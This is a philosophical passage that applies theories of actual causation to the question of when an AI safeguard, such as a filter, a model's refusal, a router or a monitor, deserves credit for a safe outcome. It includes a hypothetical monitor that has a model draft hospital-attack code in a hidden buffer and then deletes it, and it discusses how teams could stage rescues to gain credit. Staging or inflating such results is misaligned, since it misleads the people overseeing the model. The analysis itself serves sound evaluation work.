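The other solution keeps the simple model and restricts the situations we may imagine. It distinguishes a *default* value, the normal or inactive state of some part of the system, from a *deviant* value, a departure from that state. Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, offers some rough tests. A value is probably a default if we would naturally describe it as "nothing happened" or as a state that would persist if left alone, and probably deviant if it describes an event. We can also ask what comes to mind when we imagine the value away. When we imagine that a chef had not poisoned the food, we picture ordinary food. But when we imagine that someone standing and doing nothing had not been doing that, no particular picture comes to mind, which suggests that doing nothing is the default.

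By these tests, "the filter blocked the request" is deviant, because without the block the request goes through. "No harmful request arrived" is a default, because it isn't clear which harmful request we should imagine instead.

Halpern and Hitchcock use such judgments to compare whole situations. One situation is more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none have less typical ones. If each is more typical in some respect, the two are usually incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as normal as the other. Halpern and Hitchcock then add to the definition of cause the requirement that the witness situation, in which the outcome does not occur, be at least as normal as the actual one.

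For example, a fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, so each passes the but-for test. Oxygen is normally present, so a situation without it is less normal than the actual one and cannot serve as a witness. A situation without the lit match can, so the match is a cause and the oxygen is only a background condition. In a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the oxygen is a cause too.

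In the antidote story, coffee typically contains neither poison nor antidote. In the actual situation it contains only the antidote, and in the witness it contains only the poison. Each is typical in one respect and atypical in the other, so they are incomparable in typicality and the witness is not allowed. The antidote is therefore not a cause under the 2001 or 2005 version. It is not part of a cause under the modified test either, because the joint cause relied on the same witness. The absence of poison is also no longer a cause, which Halpern and Hitchcock do not find especially counterintuitive.

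The antidote is not counted as a cause here because the actual situation and the witness are incomparable in normality. Halpern's earlier paper, *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), used a numerical ranking instead. In one example, coffee with neither poison nor antidote has rank 0, coffee with one of them has rank 1, and coffee with both has rank 2. The actual situation and the witness then both have rank 1, so a rule that accepts equally normal witnesses would count the antidote as a cause. Avoiding that would require ranking poison alone as less normal than antidote alone, which Halpern and Hitchcock consider unnatural.

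The clerk's letter can be modeled with a single filter and H = T and not A, where harm (H) occurs if a harmful request arrives (T) while the filter is not ready (not A). The witness is the situation in which this happens. If most requests are harmless and the filter is usually ready, the witness is less normal than the actual situation in both respects, so the filter's readiness is not credited with the safe outcome.

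But this verdict depends on how common attacks are. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern asks whether we would feel differently about the antidote in a world where poisoning was common. Suppose that most requests to some public service are attacks and that its filter is usually unready for them. A harmful request meeting an unready filter is then normal, so it is allowed as a witness, and the filter's readiness becomes part of the cause of a harmless letter being harmless. This seems logically wrong to me, because other people's attacks have no bearing on what the filter did for the clerk. If the model includes a variable for whether the filter actually blocked something, the frequency of attacks makes no difference.

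The restriction can also imply that a safeguard was not a cause when it did stop something. An anonymous referee raised this objection with Halpern and Hitchcock, who discuss it in a footnote. In the example, a dam holds after abnormally heavy rain and a town escapes a flood. Dams typically hold, so a situation in which this one breaks is less normal than the actual one and cannot be a witness. The restriction therefore rules out the dam's holding as a cause of the town's escape. It does the same to a filter that is always on, which it treats like the oxygen.

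They reply that what is typical for the dam may depend on the rain. Under such heavy rain, it would not have been atypical for the dam to break, so the witness is allowed. For a filter, this means asking whether it would have been abnormal to miss this particular request. The reply works well for a new kind of attack that often gets past filters, but less well for a routine attack that the filter catches 99 times in 100. A miss would still be abnormal in that case, so the filter would lose credit because it is reliable. We could avoid this by taking "no block" as the default, but then the verdict depends on which default we choose.

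Halpern and Hitchcock address the broader objection that causation is objective and should not depend on norms. They answer that the equations are objective once we have chosen the variables, but that actual causation is a more specialized notion, which people use to assign responsibility after the fact. They cite an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for an important message. Only assistants are allowed to take pens. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant, although the problem depended equally on both.

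This is good evidence about how people judge, but it is less reassuring for a review in which several teams want credit, because each can argue for the defaults that favor its own safeguard. Halpern and Hitchcock do expect people to give reasons for their choice of defaults, as a lawyer would have to.

Halpern calls the added variable arguably the better solution to the antidote problem. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer go further and argue that definitions of causation don't need normality at all. Halpern disagrees, partly because nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace normality. Gallow's tornado example also counts against their view. Aunt Em sees a tornado coming, runs to the cellar and survives, although the tornado destroys the house. The equations match those of a story in which one agent has a president poisoned and a second agent, seeing this, abandons a plan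 to use explosives. The first agent caused the president's death, but the tornado did not cause Aunt Em's survival. Gallow sees nothing wrong with either model, and distinguishes the cases by noting that the second agent's inaction is a default while the destruction of a house is not.

Normality also limits how adding variables can change a verdict. Halpern proves that repeatedly adding suitable variables can switch a verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" indefinitely. But if it is abnormal for the new variables to depart from their equations, adding them cannot turn an event that played no part in causing the outcome into a cause. For AI safeguards, it therefore seems best to rely on a variable for whether the safeguard actually blocked a threat, and to use normality to check any further variables a team proposes.

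### A sprinkler that never activated

Reviewers may want to ask a language model such questions. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested five models on 454 short scenarios, each with a causal claim to accept or reject. In one of the paper's example scenarios, a small fire starts in a warehouse with a sprinkler system, and a night-shift worker puts it out before smoke reaches the sensor. The sprinklers never activate, and the room is undamaged. The correct answer to whether the sprinkler system prevented the damage is no.

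The threat in this story was real, so it is a case of preemption, in which the worker corresponds to the filter and the sprinklers to the model. The answer would be the same if there had been no fire, because in both cases a variable for whether the sprinklers put out a fire would be 0.

About 5% of the scenarios, or roughly 23, involve preemption. Chang reports scores for broad levels of causal reasoning, not for these scenarios separately. The most relevant level contains 100 counterfactual claims, which the models could call valid, invalid or conditional on missing information. GPT-4-Turbo correctly rejected 75% of the invalid claims, while the newer GPT-5.2 rejected only 20%. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with Chang's breakdown of errors, where excessive hedging accounts for 15%.

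"Conditional" is the wrong answer to whether the sprinklers prevented the damage. It would be a reasonable answer to whether they would have activated in time without the worker, since the story doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "conditional" to the first question has confused being ready to prevent damage with actually preventing it, though the scores don't show how often this happened.

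Chang also found that, on claims about interventions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75.2% of its correct answers after a user suggested they might be wrong, and GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7%. A team arguing for its own filter could put similar pressure on a model. The tests ended in January 2026, so newer models may do better.

### Deterrence

Sometimes a safeguard is the reason no threat came. If a burglar sees police on the corner and goes home, the police caused the safe outcome. The running example cannot represent this because its equation for T does not include the safeguard. It would need an arrow from the safeguard's known presence to the arrival of the threat.

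Take a single filter again, and let I be 1 if someone intends to ask for attack code. Let K be 1 if that person expects the filter to stop the request, and D be 1 if this expectation puts the person off. The equations are:

- K = A (the person's expectation is accurate)
- D = I and K
- T = I and not D
- F = T and A
- H = T and not F

If I and A are both 1, the person is deterred, so T, F and H are all 0. If A were 0 instead, K and D would also be 0, so the request would arrive, nothing would block it, and H would be 1. The filter's readiness is therefore a but-for cause of the safe outcome, even though the filter never blocked anything.

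If nobody intended an attack (I = 0), setting A to 0 changes nothing, and the filter gets no credit. The variable D matters here for the same reason as "neutralized" in the antidote story. Without it, T = I and not K, and the filter's readiness would again be part of a joint cause, this time with the absence of an attacker. A claim of deterrence therefore needs evidence that the filter deterred someone. A log with no attacks is not enough, because it looks the same whether attackers gave up or never existed.

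Credit for the safe outcome also depends on what the would-be attacker believed. A developer could announce a filter but never switch it on, so that K = 1 while A = 0. If the announcement deters an attacker, it is a cause of the safe outcome, but the filter's readiness cannot be a cause because the filter was not ready.

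## When the safeguard creates the threat it removes

The filter in the running example stops a threat that someone else created. A safeguard can also create a threat and then remove it, and the log may make this look like a rescue. Philosophers call this a short circuit.

In the 2007 paper that described the police on a quiet night, Hall presents a short circuit as a small network of neurons, each of which either fires (1) or stays quiet (0). The letters are Hall's and have nothing to do with the filter and the model:

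- D = C
- B = C
- F = D(1 − B)
- E = A(1 − F)

A and C both fire. A makes E fire unless F prevents it. C threatens E by making D fire, because D would make F fire. But C also makes B fire, and B stops F from firing. So D = B = 1, F = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, and E = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

If C had not fired, D and B would both have been 0. F would still have been 0 and E would still have been 1, so C is not a but-for cause of E. C does count as a cause of E under the modified Halpern-Pearl test, which lets us hold D at 1 because D actually fired. Setting C to 0 then makes B = 0, F = 1 and E = 0, so D = 1 is the witness.

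Few people would agree with that verdict in an everyday case. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (Gallow, 2018) retells the story of a hiker, Matthew, who sees a boulder rolling toward him and jumps aside in time. He jumped because the boulder came loose, and the jump saved him, but the boulder did not cause him to survive. To say that it did, we would have to imagine a case in which the boulder never came loose but was still rolling toward him.

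Ordinary attacks have this structure too. Suppose the filter in the one-filter version of the running example reads a copy of each message on arrival while the original waits in a queue. Let L be 1 if a harmful request is in the queue. Then L = T, F = T and A, and H = L and not F. Holding L at 1 and setting T to 0 makes F = 0 and H = 1. Under the modified test, the attacker's request is a cause of the absence of harm, because the request set off the filter. Without L in the model, the request does not count as a cause.

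### Why causes do not always form chains

In Hall's network, C caused B, because B would not have fired without C. B also caused E, because setting B to 0 while D stays at 1 makes F = 1 and E = 0. If causation always passed along a chain, C would have caused E.

Lewis's 1973 theory counts any chain of dependence as causation. In Gallow's example, Chris smokes, gets cancer, has chemotherapy and survives. The survival depended on the chemotherapy, the chemotherapy on the cancer, and the cancer on the smoking, so on Lewis's theory smoking caused Chris to survive. Lewis accepted such results. Most others take them as evidence that causation is not transitive, meaning that C can cause B and B can cause E without C causing E.

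The chain fails because its two links are tested in different situations. To test whether E depended on B, we remove B and leave the threat in place. But removing C also removes the threat C created, so B has nothing left to cancel.

Some causal chains fail for a simpler reason. In another of Gallow's examples, a dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left. The bite explains why he used his left hand rather than his right, but the taxi stopped because he hailed it with his left hand rather than not hailing it at all. A theory can reject this chain by requiring the two contrasts to match. That requirement does not rule out the chain in Hall's network, where the contrasts already match because each neuron either fires or doesn't.

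Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, describes a causal chain that contains no prevention, which answers the objection that B only prevented something and that prevention isn't real causation. Someone has given a victim one dose of poison. A bodyguard adds just enough antidote to neutralize it, which prompts a second poisoner to add more poison, and the victim dies. The antidote caused the second poisoning, which caused the death, yet most people would deny that the antidote caused the death.

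For a safeguard with several steps, this means that credit for the last step does not automatically extend to the safeguard as a whole.

### Two bodyguards stage a rescue

In Hitchcock's example, an assistant bodyguard who wants a promotion puts a harmless antidote in the victim's coffee. A friend, Buddy, then adds a normally lethal poison that the antidote neutralizes. Buddy doesn't want to hurt anyone and would not have added the poison without the antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives, and the assistant appears to have foiled an assassination.

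The equations are:

poison = antidote

survival = max(1 − poison, antidote)

Without the antidote there would have been no poison and the victim would have survived anyway, so the assistant gets no credit under the but-for test. But if we hold the poison at its actual value of 1 and remove the antidote, survival is max(0, 0) = 0. The antidote is therefore a cause of survival under the modified test.

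The 2001 and 2005 Halpern-Pearl definitions agree, as does the test in Hitchcock's *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001). The test is whether there is a path from cause to effect along which the effect depends on the cause when everything off the path is held at its actual value. Hitchcock named the story "Counterexample to Hitchcock".

Now compare an ordinary poisoning with a backup. An assassin poisons the coffee and the victim dies. If the assassin had not done it, a second assassin would have:

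backup's poison = 1 − assassin's poison

death = max(assassin's poison, backup's poison)

Everyone agrees that the assassin caused the death, although the victim would have died anyway. The staged rescue has the same equations in different notation. Let "clean" be 1 if Buddy leaves the coffee alone, so clean = 1 − poison. Then clean = 1 − antidote, and survival = max(antidote, clean). The variables also have the same actual values in both cases. The same pattern appears in the running example when a harmful request has arrived and the model is ready to refuse it.

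| Case | Candidate cause (actually 1) | Alternative = 1 − candidate (actually 0) | Outcome = max of the two (actually 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning with a backup | The assassin poisons the coffee | The backup poisons it | The victim dies |
| Staged rescue | The assistant adds the antidote | Buddy leaves the coffee alone | The victim survives |
| Filter with early exit | The filter blocks the request | The model refuses it | No harm occurs |

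This is another instance of the isomorphism problem. A test that uses only the equations and the actual values must give the same result for all three rows. If the filter counts as a cause under the test, so does the assistant, and a test that rules out the assistant also implies that the assassin did not cause the death. A more refined rule about which variables to hold fixed cannot change this, because it would apply equally to every row.

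A rule against holding fixed anything that the candidate cause brought about would deny credit to the assistant, but also to the filter. The poison was an effect of the antidote, and the model's failure to refuse was likewise an effect of the filter's block.

The extra variable that solved the no-threat case does not help either. In that case, "neutralized" was 0 because the coffee contained no poison, but here it is 1 because the antidote did neutralize some. Likewise, a log entry showing that a filter blocked a harmful message rules out a false alarm, but the investigator still has to ask where the message came from.

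Hitchcock reports that many people judge that the assistant deserves no credit, but some have the opposite intuition and many have none. This is too little agreement to refute a theory outright. A developer has a more practical reason to care about the judgment, since a test that credits staged rescues would reward teams for staging them.

### A harmful draft that the monitor deletes

In a hypothetical case, someone asks an assistant for code to attack a hospital's records server, and the model would refuse. But the developer has added a monitor to test what the model can do. When a request looks suspicious, the monitor prompts the model to write a full answer in a hidden buffer instead of refusing. The monitor then inspects the draft and deletes it, and the user gets an error notice. The log records one harmful answer caught and destroyed.

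Let M be 1 if the monitor runs, W be 1 if the model writes the harmful draft, and X be 1 if the monitor deletes it. H is again 1 if the user gets the code. On this occasion:

- W = M
- X = M
- H = W and not X

In the actual case, M = W = X = 1 and H = 0. Under the but-for test, the monitor did not cause the safe outcome. If M were 0, the model would have refused and there would have been no draft, so W and X would both be 0 and H would still be 0.

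The modified test does credit the safeguard. We hold W at its actual value of 1 and set M to 0. Then X = 0 and H = (1 and not 0) = 1. So M = 1 is a cause of the safe outcome, with W = 1 as the witness.

Unlike the monitor as a whole, the deletion passes the but-for test, because setting X to 0 while M stays at 1 gives H = 1. It is true both that the deletion step kept the code from the user and that the user would have been just as safe without the monitor. A report that counts deleted drafts as attacks stopped by the monitor wrongly implies that the first claim contradicts the second.

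If the deletion had failed, X would have been 0 and the user would have received the code. Setting M to 0 would then have prevented the harm, so the monitor would have been a but-for cause of it. When the model is ready to refuse, this monitor can cause harm but cannot prevent any.

If the model was instead not ready to refuse, W would be 1 with or without the monitor, and setting M to 0 would give H = 1. The monitor would then be a but-for cause of the safe outcome, as in any real rescue. The log entry could be identical in both cases, so an investigator needs evidence of what the model would have written without the monitor's instruction.

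### Ranking the ways one variable can depend on another

The repairs all add information about what is normal, as the normality ordering of Halpern and Hitchcock did when there was no threat.

Comparing variables one at a time is not enough here. Coffee normally contains neither poison nor antidote. In the staged rescue it contained both, while in the witness it contains only poison. The witness departs from normal in one respect rather than two, so it is allowed, and the antidote still counts as a cause.

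But the ordering ranks whole situations, so it can also rank the ways in which Buddy's action might depend on the assistant's. It would be most normal for Buddy never to poison the coffee, less normal for him to poison it only when it contains the antidote, and least normal for him to poison it when it doesn't. The witness for the assistant's causing the survival requires that last possibility, so we can exclude that witness, and the assistant no longer counts as a cause of the survival. In the poisoning with a backup, the witness requires only that neither assassin acts, which is perfectly normal, so the assassin remains a cause of the death.

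The ranking is less helpful for the two AI cases. We credit the filter by imagining that a model ready to refuse a request answered it instead, and the monitor by imagining that a model ready to refuse wrote the harmful draft without being told to. These events are strange in much the same way, so a ranking that excludes one witness will probably exclude the other.

### Hitchcock's self-contained networks

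Hitchcock's 2007 repair distinguishes real rescues from staged ones by whether the preventer is independent of the threat. In a staged rescue, the preventer is also the source of the threat, so it "gives with one hand and takes away with the other".

Hitchcock makes this exact using the default and deviant values of each variable. The *causal network* from X to Y consists of X, Y and every variable on a path of arrows between them. The network is *self-contained* if each variable in it takes its default value whenever all the variables feeding into it from inside the network take theirs. Variables outside the network keep their actual values in this check. If a variable takes a deviant value while all its inputs from inside the network are at their defaults, something outside the network must be responsible.

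Hitchcock proposes that the but-for test gives the right answer in a self-contained network, whether that answer is yes or no. If the network is not self-contained but the effect depends on the candidate cause, Hitchcock calls the relation *parasitic dependence*, because it relies on some other process, and leaves open whether it is causation. If the network is not self-contained and the effect does not depend on the candidate cause, we need another test, such as one of the Halpern-Pearl definitions.

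The network for the deleted draft is self-contained. Without the monitor there is no draft and no deletion, and so no harm. Since the safe outcome does not depend on the monitor, the monitor is not a cause. The network for the filter with early exit is not self-contained. When F takes its default value of 0, the model refuses, which is a deviant value, because a harmful request has arrived from outside the network. The but-for test's negative result is therefore not final, and we can apply the modified test, under which the filter counts as a cause.

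| Case | Does the safe outcome depend on the safeguard? | Is the network self-contained? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter blocks a harmful request | Yes | No | Parasitic dependence |
| Filter blocks, and the model would have refused | No | No | Use another test |
| Filter and model both stop the request in parallel | No | Yes | Not a cause |
| Filter is ready, but the request is harmless | No | Yes | Not a cause |
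| Monitor orders a harmful draft and deletes it | No | Yes | Not a cause |

This separates the real rescue from the staged one, which no test based on equations alone could do. But the parallel design is a serious problem. The network from the filter to the harm contains only those two variables. If the filter does nothing, the model's refusal, which is outside the network, still prevents the harm, so the network is self-contained and the filter gets no credit. The same argument applies to the model, so neither gets credit for preventing the harm.

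An anonymous referee raised this problem about two bodyguards who each add enough antidote to neutralize a real poison. Hitchcock answered that people are less inclined to see causation here than when two poisoners each add a lethal dose, and that only the first antidote to reach the coffee neutralizes anything. That is reasonable for coffee, but two filters can read separate copies of a request at the same moment, so that neither comes first. The account then gives neither filter credit, even though both worked as their developers intended.

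Even with early exit, credit depends partly on which failures the investigator considers plausible. Hitchcock suggests leaving a backup preventer out of the causal model if its failure is too remote to take seriously. The remaining network is then self-contained, and the first preventer is not a cause. A filter would therefore lose credit because the AI model behind it was extremely reliable.

Hall's own network shows a further gap. If firing is a neuron's deviant state, E takes a deviant value when F is quiet, because A is making it fire from outside. The network from C to E is therefore not self-contained, so the other tests in Hitchcock's account apply, and under those C is a cause of E. If E instead stood for something that normally persists, such as a server that keeps running, the network would be self-contained and C would not count as a cause.

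### The exchange between Hall and Hitchcock

Hall used cases such as the short circuit to argue that the standard theories based on structural equations have deep problems. Hall considers the most philosophically interesting problem to be that these theories do not distinguish a system's default states from departures from those states. Hall then offered a new theory.

In *Structural Equations and Causation: Six Counterexamples*, Hitchcock (2009) responds to Hall's criticisms, presents counterexamples to Hall's own theory and diagnoses what goes wrong in them.

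The two philosophers' views were closer than this suggests. Hitchcock's 2007 account already relied on defaults, and Halpern and Hitchcock later listed both accounts among the theories that use them. The two philosophers disagreed about how a theory should use defaults. This matters for safeguards because labeling "no harm" as the default does not by itself determine who gets credit for it.

### Gallow's theory of transmitted deviance

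Gallow (2021), in *A model-invariant theory of causation*, proposes that a cause transmits deviant behavior to its effect. When a stone breaks a window, one departure from the normal state produces another. The falling boulder transmits no deviant behavior to Matthew, who was alive before it came loose and remains alive afterward. Gallow also wants the theory's verdicts to stay the same when we remove inessential variables from the model. Andreas and Günther, who defend a rival theory in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, treat Gallow's theory as their strongest competitor.

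Gallow's 2018 draft spells out when a path of arrows carries causation:

1. Each value on the path depends on the one before it, with matching contrasts.
2. The values at both ends are deviant, and the alternatives to them are defaults.
3. Where the influence of one variable on the path splits and later rejoins it, the values at the split and at the rejoining point are both deviant.

The condition about the ends of the path alone excludes the boulder and Chris's smoking, because survival is a default. It does not exclude C in Hall's network, because C and E both fire and are therefore deviant. The condition about splits excludes C, because its influence splits between D and B and rejoins at F, which does not fire. C therefore does not cause E, a result that Hitchcock's account failed to produce.

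The conditions work less well for the victim who received two doses of poison. The bodyguard's antidote, the extra poison and the death are all deviant, so the antidote appears to count as a cause of the death under the 2018 version.

For safeguards, the bigger difficulty is that a safe outcome is normally a default. Gallow still allows a preventer to be a cause if the outcome depended on it, so a filter with no backup that blocks a harmful request is a cause of the safe outcome. When a backup was ready, the outcome did not depend on the filter, and a path that ends in a default cannot make the filter a cause without that dependence. Gallow argues that this kind of preemption and a short circuit must receive the same verdict, because removing inessential variables from each leaves models of the same form. So neither the filter in the running example nor the monitor that deletes its own draft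 is a cause by itself, though Gallow allows that the preventer and its backup may be a joint cause.

Gallow mentions a possible solution without adopting it. Once a threat is under way, perhaps harm becomes the default and safety the departure from it. The filter's block would then transmit deviance to the safe outcome and count as a cause of it, even with the model in reserve. But this has to apply only to threats from outside the safeguard. Otherwise the draft in the buffer would also make harm the default, and the monitor would get credit for the safe outcome by deleting the draft.

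## Tests that require the safeguard to have produced the outcome

Hitchcock and Gallow tried to separate real rescues from staged ones by adding judgments about what is normal. Other definitions use only the equations, but they require the candidate cause to have brought the outcome about, which takes more than dependence.

### Dependence and production

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall argues that the word "cause" covers two relations. In *dependence*, E would not have happened without C, as in the but-for test. In *production*, C helps to bring E about. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, her throw produces the shattering. But the shattering does not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

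An outcome can also depend on an event that did not produce it. Suppose an insider switches off an input filter and a harmful request then gets through. The harm depended on the insider's action, but that action only removed an obstacle. Hall calls this double prevention, because one event prevents another that would have prevented the outcome.

Hall holds that production is transitive, so if C produces D and D produces E, then C produces E. Production also runs through a continuous series of intermediate events, and whether a process counts as production depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on what else was present. Dependence can lack each of these features. It can also have an absence as its cause or effect, whereas Hall does not allow absences to produce anything or be produced.

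A safe outcome is an absence of harm, so on Hall's account no safeguard can produce one. Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, instead let a chain of production pass through events that did not happen. One of their reasons is that Hall's version gives different answers when we describe the same mechanism in more detail. If E happens whenever C and D both do, D counts as producing E on Hall's version. If we then learn that D works by stopping something that would have stopped E, D no longer counts as producing E. Hall later gave up the view that there are two concepts of causation.

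### Railway switches and model routers

A test that requires only production counts too many things as causes, as another of Hall's examples shows. A train approaches a fork, and an engineer flips a switch that sends it down the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have on the right-hand track. Most people say that flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. But the flip produced the trip down the left-hand track, and that trip produced the arrival.

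An AI system has a switch of this kind if a router sends each request to one of two equally safe models. Suppose a harmful request arrives and either model would refuse it. Let V be 1 if the router picks the first model and 0 if it picks the second, and let R₁ and R₂ be 1 if the first or second model refuses. The equations are:

- R₁ = V
- R₂ = not V
- H = not R₁ and not R₂

The router picks the first model, so V = R₁ = 1 and R₂ = H = 0. If it had picked the second, R₂ would have been 1 and H would still have been 0. The router therefore fails the but-for test, which seems right because the router only chose which model would refuse. The modified Halpern-Pearl test, however, lets us hold R₂ at its actual value of 0. Setting V to 0 then makes R₁ = 0 and H = 1, so the router's choice counts as a cause of the safe outcome.

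A good test would not credit the router, but would credit a filter that blocks a request before a backup can act. Several definitions are meant to make this distinction. Their published examples are about trains, rocks and assassins, so the calculations below for routers and filters are new applications of the definitions.

### Wright's NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright, who wrote about the braking case, proposed a test for cases that the but-for test gets wrong. Under his test, a condition is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS). This means that it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it.

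Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, expresses the NESS test in structural equations. C = c directly causes E = e if C = c and some other actual facts W = w together guarantee E = e through the equation for E, whatever values the remaining variables take, and W = w alone does not. C = c is a NESS cause of E = e if a chain of direct causes connects them. Wright distrusts attempts to define causation with structural equations. Beckers replies that equations run from conditions to result, just like the causal laws Wright relies on, so using equations doesn't commit anyone to the but-for test.

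Under the NESS test, a safeguard can be a cause even if a backup would have produced the same outcome. In the running example, F = 1 guarantees H = 0 by itself, and an empty set of facts does not, so the filter's block is a cause even though the model would have refused. If the filter and the model run in parallel and both stop the request, each guarantees H = 0, so each is a cause.

The chains create a problem because they give the router credit. Its choice guarantees that the first model refuses, and that refusal guarantees that no harm occurs. The result is worse if the filter misses the request (A = 0, so F = 0) and the model refuses it. The miss was necessary for the refusal, because under early exit the model sees only what the filter lets through. The refusal then guaranteed the safe outcome, so the filter's miss is a NESS cause of the absence of harm. Beckers notes the same result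 for Suzy and calls it unacceptable. If she doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, her failure to throw counts as a cause of the breakage.

The NESS idea is also closer to the Halpern-Pearl definitions than Wright's opposition to them suggests. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) combines six definitions of sufficiency with two of necessity to produce twelve definitions of actual causation. One of these is equivalent to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, but none is equivalent to the 2001 or 2005 version.

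### Requiring the alternative to play a different role

Beckers and Vennekens add a condition they call asymmetry. If C caused E, then had C been absent, its absence would not have caused E. A cause must make some difference, even if the outcome would have occurred without it.

This test rules out the router as a cause. Picking either model leads to a refusal and a safe outcome, so the two choices play the same role. The test also rules out the filter's miss, because a block would have produced the safe outcome too. But it rules out the block for the same reason, since not blocking (F = 0) would have led to the model's refusal and so to a safe outcome (H = 0).

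Beckers and Vennekens accept that switches have the same structure as early preemption, in which Billy watches Suzy and would throw only if she didn't. They think we judge the two cases differently because we trust a railway track more than Billy's aim. They therefore leave Billy's accuracy undetermined in the model and require only that, under some assumption about it, Suzy's not throwing would not have caused the breakage. This makes Suzy's throw a cause if Billy might have missed.

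In one of their examples, from the philosopher Michael McDermott, someone catches a cricket ball that was heading for a solid brick wall with a window behind it. Most people don't think the catch saved the window, because nobody seriously expects the wall to fail. By this reasoning, a filter in front of a model gets credit if the model might have complied with the request, but not if the model was as sure to refuse as the wall was to stop the ball. As in Hitchcock's account, the filter gets less credit when the backup is more reliable.

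Beckers's *counterfactual NESS* definition instead compares the paths by which different values of C lead to the outcome. For C = c to be a cause, it must be a NESS cause of the outcome along some path of variables, and for some alternative value c′, C = c′ must not be a NESS cause of the same outcome along that path or any part of it. The filter's block is a cause because it leads directly to H = 0, while without it the safe outcome would have come about through R, which is not on the direct path. The filter's miss is not a cause, because a block would have led to the same outcome along the direct path, which counts as part of the longer path through R.

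The router passes this test as well, because one choice leads through R₁ and the other through R₂. But if we leave out R₁ and R₂ and say only that harm occurs if the chosen model isn't ready, both choices lead directly to H = 0, so neither is a cause. A developer could give the router credit just by adding variables for which model refused.

### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, try to reject switches without also rejecting preemption, and without using judgments of normality. To test whether X = x caused Y = y, we choose an alternative value x′ and, if necessary, a witness. As in the 2001 and 2005 Halpern-Pearl definitions, the variables in the witness may take values they did not actually have. But we may choose only variables that would keep their actual values if we changed X to x′ and nothing else. X = x is a cause if some choice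 meets three conditions:

1. *Dependence.* Y changes when we set X to x′ and the witness variables to their chosen values. No smaller group of these variables could have changed Y, even if we gave the witness variables other values.
2. *Production.* A path of arrows leads from X to Y. Every variable between them on the path lies outside the witness, changes its value under the interventions in condition 1, and is itself a cause of Y = y. A direct arrow from X to Y is enough.
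3. *Asymmetry.* If X had been x′ from the start, X = x′ would not have met conditions 1 and 2 for the same outcome.

The rule about witnesses excludes the router. Setting V to 0 changes both R₁ and R₂, so neither can be in the witness. With no witness, H stays at 0 and condition 1 fails. The modified test credited the router by holding R₂ at 0.

Lee and Bareinboim also discuss a version closer to a real router, a multiplexer, which passes on one of two inputs. In the AI case, let P be 1 if the first model is ready to refuse, and let Q be 1 if the second model is. Then H = (V and not P) or (not V and not Q). P and Q don't depend on the router, so they can be witnesses. Setting V and Q to 0 gives H = 1, so condition 1 holds. Condition 3 now excludes the router. If the router had picked the second model, the same argument would apply to that choice, with P set to 0 instead of Q.

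In the model of Suzy and Billy, Suzy's throw affects whose rock hits the bottle but not whether Billy throws, so we may suppose that Billy did not throw. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw either, and the path from her throw runs through her rock hitting the bottle, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails condition 2. The only path from his throw runs through his rock hitting the bottle, which did not happen and would not have happened if he hadn't thrown, so removing his throw changes nothing on the path.

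The wording of condition 2 has a small problem. The formal definition requires each intermediate variable to be a cause with the same witness as the candidate. In one of the paper's examples, a captain's order makes two riflemen shoot a prisoner. The order needs no witness, since the prisoner would have lived without it. But neither shot counts as a cause without one, because the other rifleman would still have killed the prisoner. Read strictly, the definition implies that the order did not cause the death. Lee and Bareinboim avoid this by using a different witness for the shot, as does their algorithm. The calculations below follow the algorithm.

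### The comparison with earlier definitions

Lee and Bareinboim compare their definition with earlier ones, including one from Beckers's *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), which extends causal models to cases where the equations leave some values open. In the table, "correct" means that the definition gives the answer Lee and Bareinboim consider intuitive.

| Definition | Switch | Preemption | Overdetermination |
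|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern-Pearl (2001, 2005 and modified) | Wrong: credits the switch | Correct | Correct, but the modified test needs a joint cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens | Correct | Wrong: denies Suzy credit | Correct |
| Counterfactual NESS | Wrong: credits the switch | Correct | Correct |
| Nondeterministic definition | Wrong: credits the switch | Correct | Correct |
| Productive actual causation | Correct | Correct | Correct |

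This is the authors' own comparison, on cases they chose. The entry for Beckers and Vennekens is a little unfair, because it uses a version of their definition without times. The 2018 paper assigns a time to each event, which makes Suzy's throw the only cause, because Billy's rock arrives after the bottle has broken. "Preemption" in the table means only late preemption, as in this case.

Not everyone agrees that crediting a switch is wrong. Halpern and Pearl defended it in 2005, arguing that anyone who models the tracks separately should keep in mind that one of them could fail. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, objects more generally to ranking definitions by such verdicts, because there is no consensus on many of the examples. Odenwald (2026), in *A Comprehensive Collection of Vignettes for Actual Causation*, notes that authors usually test a new theory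 by hand on a few stories and check the results against their own intuitions. Odenwald provides a shared collection of stories and code for testing theories on them. None of the language models tested on the collection did better than either of the two theories Odenwald implemented.

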